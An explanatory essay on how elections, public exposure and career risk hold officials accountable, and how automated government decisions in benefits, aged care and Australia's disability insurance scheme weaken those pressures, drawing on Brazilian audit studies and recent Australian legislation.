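# Holding government to account when AI decides: what elections, public exposure and career risk still do, and what could replace them

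## How public pressure makes an official careful

Public accountability is the set of relationships in which people who hold public power have to explain their use of it to others who can judge and penalize them. In a democracy, the best-known penalties are a lost election, a damaged reputation and a stalled career. Governments now leave many decisions about individuals wholly or mainly to software, such as who gets a benefit, whose payment stops and how much home care an older person receives. These are all *automated decisions*, whether the software follows rules written by people or uses a model trained on past cases. A program has no seat, reputation or career to lose, so these pressures can affect its decisions only through the people involved with it.

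A clerk might refuse a claim for unemployment benefit after mistaking a final payment of holiday pay for continuing wages. The refusal letter carries the clerk's name, and the claimant can ring that person, complain to the manager, write to her member of parliament or go to the local newspaper. The clerk knows this before signing, and so has some reason to check the payslip again.

Suppose a program makes the same decision. It takes the figure from the employer's records, applies a rule that counts every payment as wages, and issues the letter overnight. The claimant is as badly off as before, but nobody looked at the payslip, and it is no longer obvious who made the mistake. Somebody wrote the rule, somebody else accepted the program, a company may have built it, and a minister answers for the department.

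### What it means to hold someone to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor must answer to. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a clerk the forum is usually a manager, and for a minister it is parliament, though either may also have to answer to a court, an auditor, the press or an ombudsman (a public body that investigates complaints against government).

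Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of a penalty. Bovens included it because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He chose the broad word "consequences" because some penalties are informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and because many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties but still get results through parliament and the minister. By this definition, a department that publishes its source code is accountable only if a particular body can read the code, ask questions about it and ensure that the answers have consequences.

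Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applied the definition to algorithms and divided it into information, explanation and consequences. Busuioc still treats the actor as a human being, whether the supplier who builds the system, the manager who buys it or the official who relies on it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly treats automation as delegation, so handing a task to a machine remains a person's own act. This seems right, and it means that the refused claimant in the second version of the story has someone to hold to account, though she will have difficulty finding out who.

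### From one fault to more care next time

Accountability mostly happens after the event. For it to change what an official does beforehand, five things have to happen in order:

1. The fault becomes known.
2. Someone ties it to a particular person or body. This step is *attribution*.
3. A forum judges the conduct.
4. The judgement costs the person something.
5. The person foresees that cost the next time and avoids the fault.

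Each of these steps depends on the one before it, so the pressure stops if any of them fails. For example, a claimant who has never heard that holiday pay should not count as wages will assume that the refusal was correct, and the process will never start.

Even without software, it is often hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", because several people work on a decision and they may have left before anyone notices that it went wrong. Those seeking accountability can hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, any one member of the group, or each individual according to what they contributed. Bovens thought the last option was the fairest, but it also takes the most work because somebody has to reconstruct who did what.

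A benefits clerk does not stand for election, so the pressure they feel is mainly career risk. Elections affect them only indirectly, if at all. Voters judge representatives, representatives question the minister, the minister presses the head of the agency, and eventually a manager speaks to the clerk. Everyone in between has their own reasons to pass the pressure on or absorb it.

An official's foresight protects the next claimant. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative judgment and adjust their policies in advance, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that policy-makers may do the same. A clerk who had an unpleasant meeting with the manager in March will read payslips differently in April, and a colleague at the next desk may too. The program in the example will apply its rule in April as it did in March unless someone changes it.

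### Penalising a decision-maker and replacing one

Everything described so far is *sanctioning*, which influences conduct through the prospect of a penalty. *Selection* improves decisions by replacing a poor decision-maker with a better one. If a careless clerk moves to other duties and a careful one takes over the files, decisions improve even if the careless clerk never worried about being moved.

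*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 1999) calls one person accountable to another when the first has to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish the first. Voters have one crude tool for this, the vote, which they can use to punish an official for the last term or to choose a good one for the next. The political scientist James Fearon made this distinction central to the study of elections. The two uses can conflict. A voter who thinks only about the future will re-elect a lazy incumbent if the challenger looks worse, and an incumbent who knows this has less to fear. But the conflict largely goes away if poor results are evidence of what kind of politician the incumbent is. If some politicians always work hard and others do so only when they must, voting out a poor performer punishes that politician and also improves the odds of getting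 a good one.

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, model that case over a long period. In each period, a voter looks at the incumbent's record and either keeps the incumbent or draws a new politician from a pool. "Good" politicians always make an effort, while "opportunists" like holding office and dislike effort. When effort is not too burdensome, results track effort closely and politicians are patient, the fear of removal can keep even opportunists working all the time, but the same conditions also allow outcomes in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. When conditions are too poor for fear to keep opportunists working in every period, every equilibrium still ends with a good politician whom the voter keeps for ever. Kartik and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to politicians and their career bureaucrats.

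This is a theorem about a stylised model, and a result that holds only eventually does little for people whose claims are decided while the search is still going on. Still, it is relevant to software, because a department can replace a bad program with a better one even though fear can't make a program careful. The assumptions then need checking, namely that someone is monitoring performance, that the pool contains a better program, and that switching is easy enough.

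### A simple model of the official's choice

Sanctioning is easier to think about with a formula. Let *k* be the chance that a fault becomes known, *a* the share of the blame that attaches to the official, and *s* the size of the loss that the official would suffer if all the blame fell there. Then:

Expected loss = *k* × *a* × *s*

The official weighs this expected loss against the effort of a check that would prevent the fault. Suppose the official has a one in five chance of exposure (*k* = 0.2), would take all the blame (*a* = 1), and would suffer a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 20, so a check that takes 10 units of effort is worth making. If automation halves both the chance of exposure, to 0.1, and the official's share of the blame, to 0.5, the expected loss falls to 5 and the official skips the check.

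| Situation | *k* | *a* | *s* | Expected loss | Is a check costing 10 worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Only exposure falls | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | Break-even |
| Only blame falls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | Break-even |
| Both fall | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | No |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Because the terms multiply, the two changes together cut the expected loss to a quarter, while either alone would leave the official undecided. To restore the check through harsher penalties alone, *s* would have to rise above 200, more than double what it was.

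The formula leaves out the claimant's own loss. She might lose her home over the refusal, but this would influence the official only to the extent that it made exposure more likely or the penalty heavier. The formula also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which plainly account for some of the care officials take. How much of that care comes from pressure is an empirical question, and there are measurements of the effects of elections and exposure. In the model, the fault is also certain to occur without the check. If only half the files contained a fault, the clerk's expected loss per file would be 10, and checking every file would no longer clearly be worthwhile for the clerk.

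Automation does not have to lower *k* and *a*, either. A wrong rule that hits thousands of people creates thousands of possible complainants, which could make exposure more likely than it was for one clerk's slip. If half the blame leaves the clerk, the effect depends on where it goes. Shifting it to the person who wrote the rule might even be an improvement, because that person can prevent the same fault in every later claim with a single correction. But if people blame "the computer", nobody has gained a reason to be careful. Experimenters have tested whether people blame officials less when a machine was involved; the model only describes what would follow if they did.

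### Three degrees of automation

Much also depends on how much of the decision the software leaves to a person. In the mildest arrangement, the software advises and a person decides. Some American judges, for example, see a score from a program called COMPAS that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but they are free to ignore it. Busuioc describes a Wisconsin case in which the trial judge referred to the score at sentencing, although neither the court nor the defendant could see how the program had calculated it. The state's supreme court found no breach of the defendant's right to due process. The judge was answerable for the sentence, but no one in court could fully examine the reasoning behind it. Busuioc warns that in such conditions the human reviewer risks becoming "a hollow check".

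Officials can also have less freedom to ignore advice in practice than they have on paper. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* gives the example of a personnel officer who uses a rating program to rank job applicants. Management encourages its use, time is short, and nobody has explained to the officer which cases the program handles badly. The officer formally makes the decision but follows the rating every time, and could give only a poor explanation of any particular result.

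In a stronger form, the software's result stands unless someone intervenes. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which makes job seekers complete set activities in return for income support, worked largely in this way. In 2022 parliament changed the law to give human decision-makers more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. The computer system did not change, and for more than two years it went on stopping payments incorrectly, as iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* (2025) examined why the employment department had failed to build into its own processes a change it had developed itself. Because the system stopped payments by default, whereas a clerk's inaction would have left them running, a person had to notice the problem before anyone could use their discretion.

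In the strongest degree, no one handling the case may change the software's result. The case worker has no *override*, meaning the legal and practical power to replace that result in a particular case. One example is Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts older people into funding levels for care. The country's national audit office, in ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, describes it as a rules-based algorithm. An assessor visits and enters the person's answers, and the algorithm produces the level. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include guidance for assessors from November 2025. The guidance kept the override for short-term care and for some moves into residential care, but barred assessors from using it to change anyone's ongoing home-support level, for example from 3 to 4.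 Formally, a human "assessment delegate" still makes the decision under the Aged Care Act.

The same papers include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of the tool's trial data, which covered 22,002 assessments. The consultants considered it important that a human might still make the final funding decision, and wrote that they had not examined whether the system would perform well enough to be used without one.

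At a Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were then for, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. In the model, an assessor who spots a wrong result can put as much effort into the check as the benefits clerk did and still prevent nothing. Raising *s* for that assessor wouldn't help and might tempt them to enter different answers, so the pressure has to reach whoever can change the rules.

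In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing delegates to replace the result with their own decision when it was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The investigation did not establish how often the tool gets the level wrong. EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) that the department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases, and that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

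## What elections, exposure and career risk achieve with human officials

Some of the best evidence on how well these pressures work comes from audits of Brazilian municipalities. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 people spends a week or more examining the accounts, inspecting building sites and hearing residents' complaints. The comptroller's office then publishes its findings and sends them to prosecutors, the local council and the media. Because the lottery decides which municipalities are audited and when, researchers can compare places that differ in little else.

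*Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, by Ferraz and Finan, describes some of the many cases of corruption the auditors found. One municipality paid R$5 million for a road of about nine kilometres that should have cost R$1 million, and the contractor gave the mayor's family an apartment. Elsewhere, officials posted calls for school-lunch bids an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother replied in time.

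### Mayors who can run again

Brazilian mayors may serve at most two terms in a row. First-term mayors can seek re-election, but few second-term mayors have much of a political future. Of the mayors in their second term from 2001 to 2004, only 12% won the office back in 2008, and only 9% ran for higher office.

In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports to compare 270 first-term mayors with 206 second-term mayors. Corruption accounted for 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the towns and the mayors, they estimated that the share was 27% lower under first-term mayors.

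The lottery chose the towns but not which of them had first-term mayors. Second-term mayors have already won twice, so they may be better at both politics and stealing. To check this, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win again, and separately compared towns where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with towns where the incumbent had barely lost. The gap remained in both comparisons. It also remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience, although the data could not fully rule out that mayors learn to steal over time.

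In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election cut the share of money lost to corruption by 9 percentage points, but in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors behaved much alike. Plausibly, a mayor with no election ahead still holds back when a journalist or prosecutor is nearby, which would mean that other penalties can partly replace elections. But towns with prosecutors probably differ from towns without them in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

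### What voters do with bad news

Elections can discipline officials only if voters react to what they learn. The 2008 paper *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* used the timing of the audits to test whether they do. Of 373 municipalities whose mayor could run again, 205 were audited before the October 2004 election and 168 after it. Both groups had similar levels of corruption, but only voters in the first could learn about it from the audit before they voted.

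On average, re-election rates were only 3.6 percentage points lower where the report came out before the election, which is well within the margin of error. But the effect depended on what the report found, because voters already expected some corruption. A report with two violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, and one with three cut it by almost 14. In towns with a local radio station, a clean report raised the mayor's chance by 17 points.

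The evidence for these well-known numbers is fairly weak. The preferred estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and even then it is significant only at the 10% level. Including them cuts the estimated effect per violation by nearly half, and what remains could easily be due to chance.

A decade later, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test, reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. They coordinated randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, and committed in advance to publishing the pooled result whatever it was. Six trials went ahead, with 24,007 observations in total. In the two months before an election, researchers gave individual voters accurate information about the incumbent by flyer, text message or video. Some voters learned that the incumbent had done better than they thought,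 and others learned that the incumbent had done worse.

Neither kind of news had a significant effect on votes. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2). The estimate for bad news was also positive, at 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5), although bad news would be expected to lower support. Dunning and colleagues also ran 18,886 versions of the analysis to check whether their analytical choices had produced the null result, and fewer than 1% showed a significant effect on vote choice. The Brazilian trial, which extended the earlier work on audits by telling people whether an auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts, found no significant effect either.

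The two sets of findings are closer than they look. Among mayors who ran again, those audited before the election had a change in vote share 3.2 points worse than those audited later, and the pooled trials could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. The trials also gave voters the information privately, one at a time, whereas the Brazilian audit findings were broadcast on the radio and printed in rival candidates' leaflets. Three of the trials also tested a version in which voters received the information in public. Pooled, these versions showed a large effect for good news and none for bad news, but a single trial accounted for most of that result.

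More worryingly, the information did not, on average, change what voters thought of a politician's honesty or effort. Voters are unlikely to punish a politician over information that does not change their opinion of him or her.

Even a voter who does revise their opinion has only one vote to cover every issue. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) applies this point to the officials who regulate utilities in American states. When a politician appoints the regulator, electricity prices are one of many things on which voters judge that politician, and few will switch sides over them. The politician can therefore favour the utilities, which care about little else, without losing many votes. When voters elect the regulator directly, prices are nearly the only issue. As the argument predicts, states that elected their regulators had policies more favourable to consumers,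 although states choose their own systems and other differences between them may explain some of the result. The logic applies widely. A minister responsible for benefit claims is in the same position as the appointing politician, because wrongly refused claimants are seldom numerous enough to decide an election about taxes and hospitals.

### Separating votes from other penalties

Corrupt mayors risk legal penalties as well as losing votes. The audit report also goes to prosecutors and the police, and a mayor convicted of misconduct cannot run for any office for at least five years. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) tried to estimate how much each risk deters corruption. If nearly all the deterrence came from the risk of losing votes, there would be little hope of replacing elections with formal penalties.

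By early 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. The repeats allowed a new comparison between municipalities facing their first audit and others in the same lottery and state that had, by chance, been audited before. Across 983 audits between 2006 and 2013, municipalities with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by about 20%.

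Avis and colleagues favour the explanation that past audits still influence mayors because mayors do not know how likely the next one is. The government held as many as seven audit lotteries in some years and only one in others, and the chance of an audit during a four-year term ranged from about 9% in one state to 26% in another. On this account, a mayor who has seen an audit in their own town, or heard about one in a neighbouring town, comes to think another is more likely. Consistent with this, each additional audited neighbour cut corruption by 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station but had no detectable effect in towns without local media.

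To separate the fears, the economists built a model of a mayor's choice. Call the effort that a mayor puts into stealing *e*, and let *p* be the chance of legal action for each unit of that effort, which rises with the perceived risk of an audit. The expected legal cost is *b*₀*pe* + *b*₁*pe*², where *b*₀ and *b*₁ set the size of the penalty. The squared term means that heavier theft attracts a disproportionately heavier expected cost. Each extra unit of effort brings the mayor a gain of 1, so a mayor in their last term keeps going until the next unit would cost as much as it yields:

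1 = *b*₀*p* + 2*b*₁*pe*, which gives *e* = (1 − *b*₀*p*) / (2*b*₁*p*)

Anything that raises *p* therefore lowers *e*. With the penalty sizes the paper assumes (*b*₀ = 8 and *b*₁ = 4), a *p* of 0.025 gives *e* = 4, and raising *p* by 10% lowers *e* to about 3.5. For a first-term mayor, *e* is lower still, because theft that voters notice puts the second term at risk. Legal penalties restrain all mayors, but elections restrain only those who can run again, so comparing them with mayors who cannot helps to identify the size of each effect.

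The economists fitted the model to the audit and election data. They then removed the effect of audits on legal action and, separately, on what voters can see, and measured how much corruption rose in each case.

| How audits reduce corruption | Reduction | Standard error | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and other non-electoral costs | 13.8% | 6.7 | 72% |
| Fear of losing the next election | 5.3% | 3.0 | 28% |
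| Voters replacing worse mayors | under 0.1% | under 0.1 | under 1% |

The total is larger than the 7.9% in the direct comparison, presumably because municipalities facing their first audit already had some fear of being drawn in the lottery, and the model removes that fear too.

The 72% gives some support to the idea that formal penalties could stand in for votes, but less than it first appears to. Avis and colleagues label it "legal", yet it covers every consequence for the mayor that does not depend on re-election, including damage to reputation. The standard errors are also wide enough that the true split could be quite different. When the economists compared first-term and second-term mayors' responses to audits directly, without the model, they found no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

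The tiny figure for replacement comes from a sample in which voters rarely had an audit report when they decided whether to keep a mayor. Only about 30% of the mayors were in their second term, and only a tenth of those had been audited in the term before. Among the few mayors whose voters did have a report, selection reduced corruption by 2.4%. Replacing bad decision-makers could still work well when someone has both the information and the power to do it regularly.

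In the model, a 10% increase in the legal penalty would cut corruption by nearly 10% among mayors in either term. Raising the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points, which would roughly double it, would cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. The audit estimates depend on assumptions about how mayors form their beliefs, according to the paper.

Experiments elsewhere, several of them summarised by Avis and colleagues, also suggest that the risk of detection matters. When Brazil's comptroller warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. In Indonesian villages, the economist Benjamin Olken found that missing spending on road projects fell by 8 percentage points, from 24%, when an audit was certain. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published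 just before an election reduced corruption sharply at first, but the improvement had faded by later rounds. The Brazilian lottery may have done better because mayors could not predict when they would be audited.

### Theft and carelessness

All of these results are about stealing. The Brazilian auditors also recorded mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine, expired school lunches and improperly completed forms. An earlier audit made no detectable difference to mismanagement (the estimated reduction was 2.3%, with a standard error of 4.2). Re-election prospects did not help either. Ferraz and Finan had expected no gap between first-term and second-term mayors on violations that voters find hard to see, and the data from the 366 municipalities where they could measure this matched their expectation.

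The likely reason is that mayors faced no penalty for mismanagement. Municipalities with more corruption faced more legal action afterwards, but those with more mismanagement did not. In the simple model of an official's choice, an audit raised *k*, the chance that mismanagement became known, but *s*, the loss that followed, stayed near zero.

A wrongly refused benefit claim is more like the spoiled medicine than the rigged road contract. Nobody profits from it, it is dull, and usually only an expert can spot it. The same pressures therefore probably do less to prevent careless decisions than their headline effects on corruption suggest, even when every decision-maker is human.

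### Exposure without an election

Exposure can work on people who never face voters. Public hospitals in the city of Buenos Aires were paying quite different prices for identical supplies. Prices fell by 15% after the government began circulating what each hospital paid, according to the summary by Avis and colleagues. This happened during a wider crackdown on corruption, so publicity may not explain the whole drop.

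The cleanest evidence on exposure is about private employers. In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, began to issue press releases about serious violations if the fine was above a cut-off. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared workplaces near those fined just above the cut-off with workplaces near those fined just below it. A press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

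That is a large effect for a page of text, and most of it came from employers who had not yet been named. They knew what counted as a violation and how to fix it, and they had customers, workers and neighbours whose opinion mattered. A government department has some of the same reasons to care about publicity, but the people it serves usually cannot go elsewhere.

After devolution, England continued to publish school league tables and introduced public ratings for hospitals, while Wales dropped its league tables and did not introduce such ratings. Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *Does "naming and shaming" work for schools and hospitals?*, treated the split as a natural experiment and concluded that England did better on both exam results and hospital waiting times. With only two countries, it is hard to rule out other differences between them. A bad rating in England could also endanger a hospital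 chief executive's job, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of shame from that of career risk. League tables also reward whatever they measure, so an agency ranked on how quickly it processes claims could climb the table by refusing people faster.

### Careers inside the bureaucracy

For officials who decide individual cases, career risk consists mostly of postings and promotions. *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) reports a two-year experiment with 525 property-tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. In the treated groups, inspectors chose their next posting in order of performance, best first. Tax revenue grew 30 to 41% faster as a result. The scheme cost little, since somebody had to fill each posting anyway.

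In India, promotion prospects seem to matter in a similar way. Bertrand and colleagues (2020), in *The Glittering Prizes*, studied the elite civil service, where promotion depends heavily on seniority and everyone retires at a fixed age, so officers who join late have little chance of reaching the top. People who dealt with these officers rated them as less effective, and the government suspended them more often. The gap narrowed after a reform raised the retirement age, which gave late joiners a better chance at the top jobs. The study was not randomised and measured performance mainly through other people's opinions, but the effect of the reform makes it harder to attribute the pattern to late joiners being less able.

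Both studies are mainly about rewards, and penalties may work differently. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* examines how the Brazilian audits affected appointed municipal staff. Corrupt bureaucrats can face severe sanctions under Brazilian law, and the same audits helped to remove corrupt politicians. Yet the only short-run improvement among staff was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted for four years. Perhaps the sanctions rarely reached anyone below the mayor. Any proposal to make officials personally answerable has to account for the fact that legal penalties had less effect on staff than they appear to have had on mayors.

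### When each lever works

Elections restrain politicians who want another term and could lose it. In Brazil the effect was stronger where the previous election had been competitive, which suggests that mayors with safe seats can steal more without being voted out. Voters also need news that differs from what they already believed, concerns a politician they can identify, and is public enough for rivals to use. Even then, the issue has to matter enough to change votes that also depend on many other issues. Theft from school lunches may do that in a small town, but a benefits office's error rate is unlikely to.

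Exposure requires someone to inspect regularly and publish the findings in a form outsiders can follow. It works best when the people exposed, or those who fear they will be next, know how to correct the fault and depend on the opinion of whoever is watching. Local media greatly extend its reach, as the response to neighbours' audits showed. Unpredictable timing probably also helps, because officials who know when an inspection is coming can prepare for it.

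Career incentives work only if a superior can tell good work from bad and controls something the official wants. Tax revenue is easier to measure than the care a clerk takes over a difficult claim, and if a manager rewards only speed, clerks will put speed ahead of care. The reward must also be attainable, which is why officers who are near the end of their careers or too junior respond less.

Formal penalties require an institution able to impose them. After audits in Brazil, legal action rose mainly in municipalities with a local judicial district, where the increase reached 35%. In other municipalities, the auditors' report made almost no difference to the chance of a crackdown or a conviction.

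## Where the pressure is lost when software decides

Brazilian mayors stole less when they thought auditors might visit. A program that decides benefit claims can't be deterred this way, but the people who design, buy and run it can. Their worry protects claimants only if the same five steps work as with a human official, from the discovery of a fault to the foresight that prevents the next one. Automation affects every step, sometimes for the better.

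### How a fault stays hidden

The program that counts holiday pay as wages issues wrong refusals in the same format and wording as correct ones. When clerks decided, two claimants in the same position might compare letters and find that only one had been paid. Now both get a refusal, and their matching letters make the rule look right.

Clerks also come across faults by handling cases. A clerk who has to apply a bad instruction on holiday pay hears claimants complain about it, and may query it with a manager or tell a journalist. If each clerk independently has a 2% chance of raising the problem, the chance that at least one of 50 clerks does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If automation leaves only three people who see such cases, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence each other, but the drop is large whenever any one clerk is unlikely to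 speak up.

The number of claimants affected can make up for some of this lost pressure. A good log also lets a department find every affected file in one search, which an office of clerks could not do, but someone has to suspect a fault first.

### Blame and judgement

Once a fault is known, the refused claimant has less reason to blame any one person, because more people were involved. A policy team chose the rule, the supplier's engineers turned it into code, a purchasing official accepted the product, and an operations manager runs it. Each can point to what somebody else did, often truthfully, since the engineers followed the specification and the policy team never saw the code.

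Dividing blame among several people weakens the pressure on each of them, even if the total stays the same. In the simple model of an official's choice, the clerk expected to lose 20, so a check costing 10 was worth making. If five people share the blame equally, each expects to lose only 4, so none of them makes the check.

The forum then needs reasons to judge the conduct. A manager can ask a clerk why she refused a claim. When software follows hand-written rules, an investigator can trace a refusal to a particular line and ask whether that line reflects the law. When the software is a model trained on past cases, the forum may have a complete record of the inputs and outputs but no reason it can assess.

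How often this happens depends partly on what the department asked for. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject the idea that AI is necessarily opaque and point to existing standards on transparency. They warn that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because a department that thinks AI can't be accountable may buy a system that doesn't keep the necessary records.

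An appeal body that decides one case at a time can restore one person's payment while the program keeps denying payment to everyone else in the same position.

### Penalties and foresight

The fourth step, in which someone loses something because of the judgement, does not work on a program. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies depend on their staff's "responsiveness to penalty". People want to avoid jail partly because their lives are short, and they value promotion for the security and power it brings. A department can delete a program, but the department bears any loss that results.

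Penalties did not always put much pressure on human clerks either. Schmitz and Bryson describe what the political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge call the "public service bargain", in which officials accept limits on their discretion in exchange for job security and diffused responsibility. A clerk who follows the rules bears little or no blame for the result. So if the rule itself is wrong, the clerk never had much to fear from applying it, and automation mainly removes the chance that the clerk would object.

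The fifth step is foresight. A program won't anticipate a scandal unless its makers design it to. They could try training a model to predict which refusals would draw a complaint, or how an ombudsman would judge them, and to send the risky ones to a person. The model would check every file whether or not anyone was watching, whereas human officials seem to take more care when they expect an inspection.

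The weakness is that the model is trained to avoid complaints rather than harm to claimants. Suppose the department counts a second look as a loss of 10 and a complaint as a loss of 100. The model will flag files for a second look when the chance of a complaint is above 10%. A claimant with a lawyer, at 20%, gets the second look, and an isolated claimant, at 5%, does not, even if both refusals are equally wrong. Officials who fear complaints may make the same distinction, though some also act on conscience. Training the model on harm to the claimant would be better, but the department would still decide how much weight that harm gets and could lower it when money is short, so public pressure would reach the model only through whoever sets the weight.

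### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies calls a structure an "accountability sink" if it absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody answers for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest later arrives to find the room unready. The desk clerk can offer a voucher but has no way to pass the complaint back to the executive.

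According to Davies, a sink has to break a link to work, so that feedback from the person affected cannot change how the system operates. This definition is about feedback more than blame. If a refused claimant rings the benefits office, the operator may apologise and log the call, but the office is still a sink if nothing the claimant says can change the rule. An office that never punishes anyone but passes every complaint to the person who writes the rules would not be a sink.

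Davies adds what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, which says that a person can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Under this law, an Australian aged-care assessor who cannot override the algorithm is not accountable for its decisions, but whoever controls it is. Taken literally, though, the law would also excuse a minister who deliberately gave up the power to intervene. A more sensible version would hold the minister accountable for giving up that power.

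Organisations built such sinks long before they had AI, as A Working Library notes. A call centre with a fixed script can act as one. Software makes a sink cheaper to build and easier to mistake for a technical necessity.

### Who answers under Australia's disability insurance law

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). In May the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in spending. The bill also allowed computer programs to make decisions. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 12 (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026), and it became law on 20 August (NDIS official site, 2026).

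The power to automate extends to decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The bill listed paying or rejecting claims and approving plans under the older planning rules, and let the minister add other decisions by an instrument that parliament can disallow. Mark Butler, the minister, argued that automating basic administrative work would free skilled staff to deal with people, according to Campaspe News' *Panel to probe NDIS as scheme hit with sweeping reforms*.

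The law allows a program to be used only after the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme has authorised that use in writing. The chief executive cannot delegate this power, remains responsible for what the program does, and may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable". On paper, this makes it clearer who is responsible than it is for most automated decisions, and it satisfies Davies's law.

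The law also requires some exposure. When people must be notified of a decision, they must be told that a program made it. The chief executive must also publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The government added this requirement in July and described it in *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Australian Government, 2026). The agency's annual report must include information on results that the chief executive rejected or replaced. That figure will cover only the faults that someone found, so a low number could mean that the program is accurate or that nobody is checking.

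For decisions that involve judgement, the chief executive must publish a standard procedure for the program to follow every time. The relevant circumstances also have to be objective enough for a program to detect. This moves the judgement from the officer who reads the file to the official who writes the procedure. Critics can attack a published procedure in public more easily than the unwritten habits of hundreds of officers. But a fixed procedure may fit some people badly. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher argued in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that decisions involving judgement have no single right answer and require someone to weigh the person's circumstances.

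Accounts of the right to challenge these decisions conflict. In June, Santow and Sacher warned that the bill removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer and relied instead on the chief executive stepping in. In immigration, they wrote, officials use powers of that kind only in highly exceptional circumstances. Weisenberger wrote that the right of appeal had gone altogether, but according to the memorandum, rights to merits review, in which a reviewer decides the case afresh, are unchanged. The memorandum and Santow and Sacher could both be right if people can still go to the independent tribunal but no longer get the internal review. That would still be a loss, because asking for an internal review is probably much easier than going to a tribunal and so brings more faults to light.

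The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists stronger protection for whistleblowers among the last amendments, but no amendment on automation. That protection helps only if someone sees enough cases to have something to report. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill that would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The bill was still before parliament when the tracking site OPAX recorded it in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

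### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, nominally made a chatbot called Diella a cabinet minister. The country's information society agency had already built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Its stated purpose was to fight corruption in public procurement.

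A human minister in that post could lose their job, their reputation and possibly their freedom. Diella has none of these to lose, so Rama answers for it. The president's decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Voters who dislike the results can vote against him, although procurement will be one of many issues they consider.

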